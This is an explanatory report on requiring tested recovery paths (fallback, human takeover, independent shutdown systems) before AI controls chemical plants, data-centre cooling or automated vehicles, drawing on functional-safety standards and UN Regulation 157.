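# Demonstrated recoverability as a condition for deploying AI in high-stakes functions

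## What it means for an AI system to be recoverable

Demonstrated recoverability is a proposed condition for using AI in high-stakes functions, whose failure could injure people or cut off services they depend on. An operator could hand such a function to an AI system only after tests showed that the function can keep running or return to a safe state when the AI fails, when an attacker compromises it, or when someone switches it off. The tests would therefore cover the AI and the equipment and staff around it.

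Companies already let AI run physical processes. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a Google system that read thousands of sensors in a data centre every five minutes and set the cooling equipment directly. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes ingredients for synthetic rubber, ENEOS Materials uses a model trained by trial and error on a simulator to control two valves on a distillation tower. The model has run for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by Yokogawa, which helped develop the model. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of AI in American infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky expect growing reliance on such systems to leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course.

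### Four responses to one failure

In a hypothetical plant, an AI sets the temperature in a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. A sensor drifts and reads low, so the AI increases the steam. The column runs too hot for an hour, and impure product flows into a tank before an alarm sounds.

The staff can stop the process by shutting off the steam and the feed. The idle column is in a safe state, a condition of the equipment or service in which the risk is acceptable. The plant loses production, and restarting may take hours.

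An operator can also set the steam by hand. This is human takeover, in which a person resumes a task that the AI was performing. It works if the operator has a reading other than the one that misled the AI and still knows how to run the column. Manual control may also work less well than the AI did. Before Yokkaichi began using the AI, operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes. Plant staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *“A world’s first” is now routine* said that a person cannot operate both valves at the same time. Control Global reports that steam use was about 40% lower under the AI than under manual control, so returning to manual control would raise steam use by roughly two-thirds.

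A simpler controller can also take over. Google's operators could leave AI mode at any time, which passed control to the ordinary rules and heuristics on site. Microsoft's design guideline *Fall back to other strategies* suggests using a previous technology or a simpler version of the same model. The simpler version would be a poor choice in the invented plant if it read the same faulty sensor. The fallback is whatever takes over when the AI cannot continue, whether a simpler automatic system, a person or a controlled stop.

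Finally, the staff can try to undo what happened. They can restore the last good settings and an earlier version of the model. Returning data, software or a model to an earlier state is called rollback, and it does not fix the impure product in the tank. The staff might run that product through the column again, but if it has already gone to a customer, the company can only offset the mistake with a refund or a replacement (engineers call this compensation).

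Each of these responses needs a recovery path, the defined steps from a failure of the AI to an acceptable state. A path has a trigger, an actor, a time limit and an end state. For the invented column, if the temperature stays above its limit for five minutes, the path might require the console operator to switch off the AI and, within ten minutes, have the column under manual control within stated limits. These details are easy to leave vague. Operators in a 35-day trial at Yokkaichi had the means to stop the AI but seem to have been unsure when they should. One member of staff recalled that they telephoned several times to ask whether it was all right to stop it.

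### Stopping, continuing and reversing

Discussions of AI safety often conflate three questions: whether anyone can stop the AI, whether the function can continue without it, and whether anyone can reverse the harm already done. The EU AI Act's *Recital 75*, for instance, describes "fail-safe plans" as mechanisms for safely interrupting a system's operation, which addresses only the first question. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a kill switch could itself disrupt daily operations, and that organisations need a plan for the shutdown.

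Standards bodies have separate names for some of these properties. arc42, a reference site for software architects, reproduces a definition of recoverability from the international software-quality standards as a product's ability to recover affected data and re-establish the desired state after an interruption or failure. The site also lists intervenability, an operator's ability to step into an AI system's functioning in time to prevent harm. ISO/IEC (2023) added "fail safe" as a separate property under safety in its revised general model of product quality. A technical specification on controllable AI from ISO/IEC (2024) covers the process and cost of transferring control. Recoverability in the software sense concerns the product's own data and state, so a control system could meet the definition even after an irreversible chemical release.

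*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an imaginary exercise in which operators can switch an AI off but struggle to run the plant without it. The AI has helped to run a high-pressure distillation column for about three years, adjusting its operation and filtering its alarms. It begins to recommend more aggressive settings, the column oscillates, and the security team suspects tampering. Operators switch the AI off at once. The alarm lists then grow noisier, newer staff do not know the normal manual settings, and one junior operator has never run the column without the AI outside training slides. The participants had assumed that they could stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but they find that it could take considerably longer.

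In an extended version of the essay's scenario, the oscillations open a relief valve before the switch-off, and vapour injures a worker. The staff can stop the AI, but they cannot keep the column running properly without it, and nobody can reverse the injury. The plant's separate shutdown system can still halt the column, but a halted column produces nothing. Because the scenario is invented, it shows how the three answers can differ but not how often they do.

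Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, place such events in a model with four states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. A bad temperature setting inside the controller is an error, and a limit check that rejects it returns the system to OK. A faulty train that comes to a halt has failed safely, and the railway takes it out of service and carries on. A crash is an unsafe failure. Recovery is still possible after a crash, perhaps through a revised signalling system, but the loss may be considerable. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of recovery resilience and think it suits new technologies where some failures are acceptable. They do not think it applies directly where the harm would be irreversible or of high consequence to society, though its methods could help to detect near misses earlier. For some harms, therefore, recovery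 is useful only if it finishes before the harm begins.

### When a stop is safe

A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when something fails, usually by stopping. A metal press can work this way, because it can't crush a hand once the ram has halted and a brake holds it. An aircraft can't safely lose its flight controls in the air, so it needs fail-operational design, which keeps a function going after a failure. Under the American certification guidance that Bloomfield and Rushby quote, a failure is catastrophic if it would prevent "continued safe flight and landing", so the essential functions have to last until the aircraft is on the ground.

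The same test applies to simpler machines. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contrasts a robot vacuum cleaner, which is safe once it is off, with a moving driverless vehicle, which might need to slow down gradually and send warning signals. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) states the general criterion that a system needs fail-operational behaviour when switching it off does not immediately lead to a safe state. The paper also uses a fault-tolerant time interval, the time after which a failure becomes critical. A recovery path has to reach a safe state within that interval.

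Hermann Kopetz, a specialist in real-time computing, pointed out that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer that controls it. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) cites him in a survey of how engineers use these terms. Two AI controllers might run nearly identical software, one heating a distillation column and the other cooling a data centre. The column can stand idle, but the servers keep producing heat, so switching off the cooling AI is safe only if something else keeps the cooling going or the servers shut down too. Engineers can't tell which case applies by inspecting the AI.

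Stolte and colleagues also found that engineers disagree about what "fail-operational" demands. Some expect a system to keep its full function indefinitely, while others expect it to keep only a core function for long enough to reach a safe state. A ten-minute backup may be enough for a car near a lay-by but not for an airliner over an ocean. The term "fail-degraded" describes a system that keeps running at reduced performance, as the tower at Yokkaichi would under manual control.

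It also matters which level of the system a claim refers to. A fail-silent component sends no output once it fails, but the function it serves continues if a backup takes over. An AI that is easy to switch off can therefore be part of a fail-operational service, but only if there is a working backup.

### Documented and demonstrated recovery

Demonstrated recoverability means having evidence from tests or operation that a recovery path works under realistic conditions. A document alone doesn't provide this evidence, since it can describe a path that no one has ever followed. The Effective Altruism Forum essay makes the same distinction between "fake" fallback, which exists in slide decks and risk registers, and "real" fallback, where staff have drilled the switch and managers have watched them keep the plant within its limits. It suggests asking whether an institution could run without AI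 for 72 hours, under stress, this week.

Good performance by an AI system does not show that people could take over if it failed. The first trial at Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. That is strong evidence about the AI, but because nobody took over, it is not evidence that staff could. Staff there had run the valves by hand before, but those skills fade over time. Turbomachinery Magazine (2025) reported that operators at the Fadhili gas plant intervened manually much less after the plant adopted AI control. That was presumably the aim, but it also gives operators less practice. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner cybersecurity agencies from several countries warn of this loss of skill in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, their December 2025 guidance on industrial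 control systems.

Deliberately causing the failure is one way to produce better evidence. ISO/IEC (2010) published a method for evaluating recoverability that injects disturbances from a list of common operational faults and measures the system's response. Part of the score reflects how well the system detects, analyses and resolves each disturbance without human intervention. A plant that relies on human takeover would need to include its operators in the test.

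Deliberate failure also changes the arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing alone would need about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years, to support a claim of no more than one failure per billion hours. A recovery test does not have to wait for the AI to fail. If the AI fails at a rate *f* per hour, and recovery then fails with probability *q*, unrecovered failures occur at a rate of

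*f* × *q* per hour.

Suppose the AI fails once in 1,000 hours, about every six weeks, and recovery fails one time in a hundred. An unrecovered failure then happens once in 100,000 hours, roughly every eleven years. A single successful drill is very weak evidence that recovery is this reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that *q*, the probability that recovery fails, is no higher than one in a hundred takes about 300 independent drills without a failure. That is a lot of drills for a plant crew, though an automatic switchover could complete them quickly.

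These figures hold only if the drills resemble real failures. Shutting off an AI tests the response to a loss of output, but not the response to settings that look plausible and are wrong. The invented plant had this second problem, and its bad sensor might fool the operator too. Stolte and colleagues report a principle from nuclear safety that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. The same holds for a demonstration of recovery, so the record of a test ought to state which failures it covered.

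### What a deployment gate adds

A deployment gate is a condition that a system must meet before anyone may put it into use, so missing evidence keeps the system out of service. A duty to monitor or report starts after release, and the system stays in service until evidence of trouble turns up and somebody acts on it.

In civil aviation, aircraft need certification before they carry passengers, and afterwards airlines report incidents and the regulator can order repairs. In extreme cases the regulator grounds a fleet, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019–2020. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults during service significantly improves long-run safety, even if the repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying. So duties after release are valuable, and no test before release will find every fault. The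 weakness of these duties is that people may be harmed before a fault is found.

A further reason to look at recovery early with AI is that a faulty system can realistically be withdrawn only while the function can continue without it. Pendleton and colleagues argue for putting safeguards in place now, before AI becomes so embedded in infrastructure that reversing course is prohibitively expensive. Another reason is that, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, it is currently infeasible to understand machine-learning components well enough to assure them as engineers assure flight software. They prefer to surround the AI with simpler parts that people can understand and check, and a recovery gate would require evidence about those parts. However, a gate takes time and delays real benefits, such as the steam savings at Yokkaichi, and its evidence starts to go out of date as soon as the software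 or the staff change.

Companies sometimes set their own gates, or conditions an AI system must meet before it is deployed. Before giving their model direct control, ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa trained it on a simulator, had engineers review its behaviour, and then had operators enter its recommendations by hand for six months. Control Global reports that the reviews covered the model's control actions, safety and energy benefit. A recovery gate would add a test in which someone switches the AI off during difficult operation and the crew has to manage without it.

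The agencies' guidance on industrial control covers much of what such an exercise would need. It recommends that operators provide a way to return to traditional automation or manual control, set thresholds for when to return to non-AI systems, and test away from live production first. But the guidance is voluntary, so an operator can switch the AI on without following any of it.

Making recoverability a condition for deployment requires someone with the power to refuse deployment and a test that gives grounds for refusing. Can a regulator, or an operator on its own initiative, keep an AI system out of service until someone has shown that recovery works, and for which systems would that make sense?

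## Safe states in functional-safety standards

Chemical plants already follow a practice close to requiring demonstrated recoverability before deployment, though it covers only emergency stops. Good practice is for engineers to install a shutdown system on a new unit and test it in place before anything hazardous enters the unit. This is part of functional safety, which HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, defines as the part of a plant's overall safety that depends on safety systems and other risk-reduction measures working correctly.

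Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out the method. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to chemical works, refineries and similar plants. HSE uses both as benchmarks of good practice, though neither is a law. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003) reprints the first edition of IEC 61511's main part unchanged. BSI's *Functional safety* (2017) is the British version of the 2016 edition, which keeps the same basic scheme.

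### A separate system for stopping

In the invented distillation column, a temperature sensor reads low and the AI adds too much steam. Suppose the pressure also rises. Under IEC 61511, the column would have a safety instrumented system, with sensors, a logic unit and valves dedicated to bringing the column to its safe state. A pressure sensor that the AI does not use measures the pressure. When the pressure passes a fixed limit, whatever the cause, the logic unit cuts the signal to a valve on the steam line, and a spring closes the valve.

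The AI belongs with the ordinary controls, which the standard calls the basic process control system. According to HSE, companies normally design these controls to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents, and accidents often result from their failure. The standard therefore gives them little credit. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a company can't assume that ordinary controls will have a dangerous failure less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. It also can't count on them to cut a risk by a factor of ten or more unless it builds them to the safety standard. An AI controller with an excellent record would get no more credit than any other.

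The ordinary controls must also be independent enough not to compromise the safety system. A company may share a sensor or valve between the two, but if that device's failure would at once upset the process and require the safety system to act, the company must show by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable. In the invented column, a shared temperature sensor would have given the AI and the safety system the same wrong reading. Operators also need a way to trip the valve by hand, such as an emergency stop button, that bypasses the logic unit. After a trip, the process normally stays stopped until someone resets it, so the AI could not restart the column on its own.

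Engineers have to specify the trip point, response time, safe state and test interval for each safety function, which together amount to a recovery path. They then inspect and test the installed system before the hazards are present. They check the shutdown sequence and the manual stop, feed in out-of-range readings, and see what happens when electricity or compressed air is lost. They also have to confirm that the ordinary controls do not interfere with the safety system.

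### How testing enters the safety figure

A shut-off valve may stand open for years. If it seizes, nobody may notice until the pressure rises and the valve fails to close. The standards therefore limit the average probability that a safety function fails when needed. For functions needed no more than about once a year, they divide this probability into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs).

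| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A hazard analysis determines the safety integrity level (SIL) a function needs. If the result is SIL 4, under the standard the company should consider changing the process or adding other layers of protection, because that level is very hard to achieve and maintain.

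The probability of failure depends on how often the company tests. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden in normal operation, and let *T* be the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the probability that the function has failed is close to zero. After *t* hours it is about λ*t*, as long as that number is small. It rises in a straight line to λ*T* just before the next test, so the average is

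(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2.

Suppose that λ for the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve is 0.000001 per hour, or one hidden failure in a million hours. With a test every year, *T* is 8,760 hours and the average probability of failure is about 0.0044, which falls in SIL 2. With a test every five years, the same equipment has an average probability of about 0.022, which is only SIL 1. The safety figure therefore depends on testing the recovery path, and a company that skips tests no longer has the protection it claims. IEC 61511 requires companies to set the test frequency from this calculation. It also calls for a full test after a change to the safety logic, with some exceptions for partial testing.

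The calculation is only as good as the test. HSE stresses that the probability of failure depends critically on whether tests can find hidden faults as well as on how often they happen. Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of the faults and the other 10% stay hidden until an overhaul after 20 years. The average becomes

0.9 × λ*T*/2 + 0.1 × λ × 20*T*/2 ≈ 0.0039 + 0.0088 = 0.013,

and the function drops to SIL 1 despite the yearly tests. A test that only confirmed that the logic unit had sent its signal would miss a stuck valve, and HSE notes that valves and other actuators are frequently the least reliable part of a trip. Its guidance asks for tests from end to end, under the conditions that engineers would expect in a real trip.

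Engineers can estimate λ from industry records of similar devices in similar service, so they don't need to trip one column hundreds of times. When they rely on their own experience, the 2003 text specifies at least 70% statistical confidence. A newly trained AI controller has no population of similar systems in service to provide such records.

The AI also affects how often the plant needs its safety system. Suppose the ordinary controls let the pressure past its limit once in 100,000 hours, the lowest rate a company may assume. The safety system would then fail to respond to such an event about once in 2,600 years with yearly tests, or once in 520 years with tests every five years. An AI that pushed the column to its limit every six weeks would invalidate this calculation. A hidden fault would seldom last until the yearly test, because the next high-pressure event would expose it by causing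 an accident. Accidents would then happen roughly as often as the safety system developed a hidden fault, or about once in 114 years. That is more than twenty times as often as with the ordinary controls and the same safety system, tested yearly.

The figures for people are much worse than those for good hardware. HSE puts the typical probability that an operator fails to take the correct action when needed at one in ten. It says a company may be able to reduce this to one in a hundred at best, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If a plant relies on an operator to answer an alarm, both the alarm and the operator count as part of the safety system. Operators taking over from an AI would probably be no more reliable, and might be less reliable if they had lost practice.

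### Time budgets in cars

Even a reliable trip is useless if it comes too late. For safety functions that work continuously, IEC 61511 requires that the time to detect a fault and act on it be shorter than the time the hazardous event takes to develop. In a chemical plant that may be minutes. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, applies the same rule to much shorter times. The limit is the fault-tolerant time interval, after which a fault becomes critical:

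detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval.

Suppose the motor in a car's power steering starts to push the wheel the wrong way, and the car could become dangerous after 100 milliseconds. A monitor compares the motor's actual torque with the requested torque every 10 milliseconds and reports a fault after three mismatches in a row, so detection takes up to 30 milliseconds. A relay then takes 20 milliseconds to cut the power, and the torque takes another 15 to die away. The total is 65 milliseconds, which leaves 35 to spare. If the engineers waited for seven mismatches to reduce false alarms, the total would be 105 milliseconds, which is too slow even if every part works as designed.

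Cutting power to a faulty steering motor is acceptable if a driver can still turn the wheel, but not if a computer is steering and has no other way to turn it. The car then needs a backup motor and what ISO 26262 calls emergency operation. After the car reacts to a fault, this mode keeps it safe until it reaches a safe state, such as a stop in a lay-by. Emergency operation has its own time limit because the backup can fail too. If the backup fails at a rate of 0.000001 per hour, the chance of losing it on a ten-minute drive to a lay-by is about one in six million. If the car kept driving for another 100 hours, the chance of losing the backup in that time would be about one in 10,000.

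Chemical plants have a similar arrangement. When engineers find a dangerous fault in a safety system that has no spare, the Bureau of Indian Standards text lets the plant keep running during the repair, but only for the repair time used in the engineers' calculation, and only if other measures reduce the risk by at least as much as the faulty system did. Once that time runs out, the plant must go to its safe state.

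For AI, the difficult part of the time budget is usually fault detection. The steering monitor compares the requested torque with the actual torque. If a neural network misses a pedestrian, there may be no second value to compare with its output, and therefore no detection time to include in the sum.

### Roles and classes of AI

The first edition of IEC 61511 allowed a company to use a general-purpose programmable controller for a SIL 2 function on the strength of the controller's record elsewhere only if an assessment showed that the controller did not use AI and had been tested with deliberately inserted faults. HSE's guidance is less strict about ordinary controls. It regards the use of a learning system for direct process control as novel and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks.

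ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, covers the subject more fully. It offers guidance rather than requirements on using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions around equipment that an AI controls, and using AI to help design safety functions. It grades these uses by letter. At level A, the AI is part of a safety-related system, and at level B, engineers use it only to develop one. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can still affect it, for example by making trips more frequent. At level D, engineers have isolated the AI well enough that it can't. The AI on the invented column would be at level C.

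TR 5469 also classifies AI technology by how well engineers can verify it. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing functional-safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify further methods that supply the missing evidence. They know of no adequate set of methods for class III. A small decision tree that a reviewer can read line by line might be class I, but a large neural network usually would not be.

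Role and class together explain the appeal of a conventional supervisor, a simple program or circuit that keeps an AI within fixed limits. Nobody would know how to verify a class III model inside a safety function. If the model is outside the safety function and engineers can verify the supervisor, the safety argument no longer needs proof that the model is always right. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of such arguments. At one end, which they call a pure dependability perspective, the safety argument does not rely on good behaviour by the AI at all.

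Some supervisors check the AI's commands. If the AI commands a steam valve to open to 80% and the limit is 60%, the supervisor holds the valve at 60% or passes control to a simpler controller. The pressure trip instead checks the state of the plant. In the invented column, the AI might raise the steam in small steps, each within its limits, because the temperature reading was wrong. A check on the commands could miss this, but a trip with its own pressure sensor would catch it if the pressure rose. However, tight command limits rule out some settings that would have been safe and profitable, and false trips stop production. Under IEC 61511, engineers therefore specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips.

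A SIL calculation for the AI itself would not serve the same purpose. The formula λ*T*/2 describes random hardware failures, such as those caused by corrosion and wear. The 2003 text separates these from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design, software or procedures and can't be predicted from statistics on random hardware failures. A trained model that misjudges a certain combination of readings will probably do so whenever that combination returns, and so will every copy of it. A technician can replace a seized valve found in a yearly test, but replacing the computer that runs the model would leave the mistake in place.

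Formal requirements for AI are still unfinished. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a multi-part technical specification, is meant to follow TR 5469. The German standards body DIN's page for the first part, *Artificial intelligence*, lists requirements for the same roles, for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's entry for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Road vehicles have a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

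The third edition of IEC 61508 will refer to this work if it keeps the wording of the voting draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). The draft covers class I algorithms, and class II algorithms only together with the extra requirements in TS 22440. It mentions class III only in a note that SILs can apply to hardware running an algorithm of any class. A supplier could therefore sell a SIL-rated computer running a model that nobody knows how to verify, and a buyer would need to ask whether the rating covered the computer or the model.

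Voting on the final text of the new edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) closed on 13 November 2026, according to a standards tracker that still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the edition in force is IEC (2010), which is older than nearly all the AI that companies now want to use.

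### What stayed independent at Yokkaichi

The best-documented case of AI directly controlling a chemical process follows the supervisor pattern. In a joint announcement, Yokogawa and JSR, which then owned the Yokkaichi plant, describe a column there that separates two substances with similar boiling points (Yokogawa, 2022). The AI set valves to keep the column's liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Ordinary feedback loops and model-based control had not managed this, partly because rain and snow could suddenly change the air temperature.

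The AI's commands went through the plant's existing control system. The interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, stayed in place, and the control system worked alongside separate emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. The engineers reviewed the model using past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then live data. The companies also planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned. Their announcement does not report any trial of that plan or any time the shutdown system had to act.

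The 35-day run was too short to justify removing these protections. If a system runs for 840 hours without a failure, and its failure rate is constant, one can say with 95% confidence only that it fails less often than about once in 280 hours. A company may assume a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours for ordinary controls. Supporting that rate in the same way would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. With a separate shutdown system in place, the plant could gain experience with the AI without first proving that it fails so rarely.

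ENEOS Materials, which took over the business in April 2022, formally adopted the AI in March 2023. By then the AI had controlled the column for almost a year, through changes of about 40°C in the outside temperature, and Yokogawa (2023) reports that no problems occurred. The companies also kept using the same model after modifying the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and they present this as evidence that the model is robust.

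That result is useful, but it comes from the supplier and its customer, and it concerns the AI's performance. A safety engineer would also want to know how the changes affected the shutdown system. The Bureau of Indian Standards text advises companies to review any modification to the ordinary controls, the equipment or the process, in case it alters the kind or frequency of events the safety system must handle. Giving an AI control of the valves and changing the plant around the AI are both modifications of this kind.

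### Where a simple stop is not enough

A distillation column settles once the steam and feed stop, but a reactor may not. Exothermic reactions produce their own heat, and HSE warns that they may need cooling, stirring or an injection of inhibitor (a substance that slows the reaction) for as long as the reaction lasts. The protection then depends on electricity, water and pumps, and losing any one of them may be dangerous. IEC 61511 states that some safe states require continuous control of the process. It describes safety systems that provide such control as rare and calls for each one to be designed individually. If an AI were the only controller able to hold a reactor steady, a trip that switched off the AI would remove the protection.

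Shutdowns that are safe individually can also be hazardous when they happen together. The 2003 text gives the example of many units releasing gas to the same flare, the stack where a plant burns off waste gas. Engineers have to identify such combinations in advance. Many simultaneous shutdowns would be unlikely if the units had separate controllers and their faults were independent. But one AI model running ten units could make the same mistake on all of them at once, so engineers would need to check whether the flare could handle the gas from ten simultaneous shutdowns before introducing the model.

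The safety system must also be able to detect the danger, which depends on the choice of sensor even in simple equipment. If the blades fall off a reactor's stirrer, the shaft keeps turning and a speed sensor shows nothing wrong. HSE recommends measuring torque, which reveals the loss. Other failures are harder to detect. The invented column could fill a tank with impure product at normal pressure, and only an analyser on the product line would show it. On a road, the danger may be a cyclist whom the AI has not recognised. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is difficult to build a guard for a self-driving car that does not use AI to perceive other traffic. They suggest placing simpler or different systems around a guard that uses AI, but then part of the safety argument still depends on AI.

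Finally, the equipment must be able to reach the safe state without the AI. A spring can close a steam valve, but a robot arm holding a heavy part over a walkway may need a controlled movement before it can stop safely. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that automation teams must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing a robot's authorization triggers the correct response. If only the AI can plan the movement to that state, the robot has no way to recover independently of the AI.

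An attacker can remove the independence too. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards, but IEC leaves the detailed security requirements to other standards. If one stolen password gave access to both the AI's settings and the trip limits, the attacker could raise the steam and disable the automatic shutdown. The operators would then have to notice the problem in time and use the manual stop that bypasses the logic unit.

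## Fallback rules for automated vehicles

An automated car can fail to detect a cyclist even when nothing has malfunctioned. The camera delivers a clean image and the computer runs without error, but the neural network classes the cyclist as part of the background. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it doesn't cover this case. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such functional insufficiencies, in which the system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation.

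The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which set the EU's original rules for driverless vehicles, distinguishes functional safety, which covers malfunctions, from operational safety, which covers hazards that arise without any system fault, such as missed detections, fog, sunlight and foreseeable mistakes by other road users.

Regulators have written fairly exact rules for what a car must do once its software detects that it can't continue, but they offer much less guidance on how the software should detect this. This gap matters because software that misses a cyclist may produce no signal that could start the recovery.

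### Engineering standards for trained models

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It leaves hazard analysis for the whole vehicle to those standards or to more specific documents such as ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 specification on the safety of automated driving systems. An annex of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to those systems. UL 4600, an American standard, covers the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an autonomous vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use.

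Under ISO/PAS 8800, manufacturers build a safety argument for their own system rather than meeting one accuracy threshold set for every model. ISO considered the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements that would suit every case. The specification also covers the period after release, including safety measures in the vehicle, field data, periodic re-evaluation of the argument, and fresh validation and approval of a retrained model.

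Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the specification to a model that finds road signs in video. The model's developers have to choose architectural or development measures that reduce the risk from its errors, and argue that these measures are effective together. If the model meets its requirements for only some of the inputs it might receive, they must report this limit to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who could then add another sensor, keep the vehicle out of conditions where the model falls short, or provide a fallback.

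The example's requirements for single video frames are based on an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Once a stop sign on the vehicle's path is within 80 metres, the model must detect it in 95% of frames. It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Where there is no sign, it must avoid a false detection in more than 99% of frames.

Converting a failure rate per mile into one per frame depends on how the misses cluster. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 80 metres before a road sign in 5.8 seconds, so a camera taking ten frames a second would capture the sign in about 57 frames. If a model with 95% accuracy missed one frame in twenty at every sign, it would lose about three frames each time, which would probably do no harm. If the same model instead missed every frame at one sign in twenty, the car would drive past that sign without recognising it. Glare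 or a sticker that defeats the model in one frame will often defeat it in the next, so engineers need to test whole approaches to a sign as well as single frames.

In Hawkins, a simpler program can reject an image for poor light, noise or camera damage before it reaches the model, and a rejection could start a safe-state mechanism for the whole vehicle as a fallback. This works for measurably bad images, but a sharp, well-lit picture of something absent from the training data could still get through, and the model might then be confidently wrong.

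Tests can at least show where a model starts to fail. In the example, the vehicle would drive in Britain but the images came from Germany, so the developers removed signs that do not appear on British roads. They had few images of heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. People outside the development team then assembled a separate test set. The model had to score at least 0.90 on a combined measure of finding signs, avoiding false detections and locating signs correctly. It still met that threshold under artificial haze up to 0.5 on the test's scale. To use this result for a fallback, the vehicle would need to measure real fog and begin its recovery path before the fog became too thick for the model. Hawkins leaves the safe state to be defined in the design of the whole vehicle.

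### A timed handover on the motorway

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies a recovery path almost second by second. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The driver can do other things but must remain available. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to its United Nations treaty record. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The amended version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes during a fallback stop.

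The system has to monitor the driver as well as itself. It counts the driver as available only if it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it must request a takeover. It must also request one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. The regulation requires continuous evidence that someone is there to take over, but an available driver may still make a poor decision.

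The timing of other requests depends on the reason. For an event that the system can foresee, such as the car's motorway exit, it must make the request early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. The system must make the request as soon as it detects an unexpected event, such as road works or bad weather, or a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops when the request begins.

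The car keeps driving itself while it waits, though it may slow down. The warning must become stronger within four seconds and include a vibration or similar signal the driver can feel. A driver who takes hold of the wheel in response regains control only if the system confirms the driver is attentive, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors. The driver can also override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.

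If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4.0 m/s². It may brake harder for very short periods or after a severe failure. The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be its current lane or, if it can change lanes, the hard shoulder. The system then switches itself off. The car must not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system without restarting the engine.

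These figures imply long distances. If a car travels at a constant speed *v* during the ten-second wait and then brakes at 4.0 m/s², the distance from the request to standstill is

10*v* + *v*²/(2 × 4.0).

If the driver does not respond, a car travelling at 60 km/h covers about 201 metres in the 14 seconds between requesting a takeover and stopping. At 130 km/h it covers about 524 metres in 19 seconds, so it would have to request a takeover more than half a kilometre before its exit, unless it slowed down while waiting.

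The system also has to drive safely throughout those 19 seconds, perhaps with one sensor already lost. This is the emergency operation that ISO 26262 describes. The system has to handle sudden obstacles as well. If it first detects a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead, braking from 130 km/h at 4.0 m/s² takes 163 metres, so it must start braking within about one second. That is too little time to wait for the driver, and the regulation requires the system to stop behind the lorry on its own.

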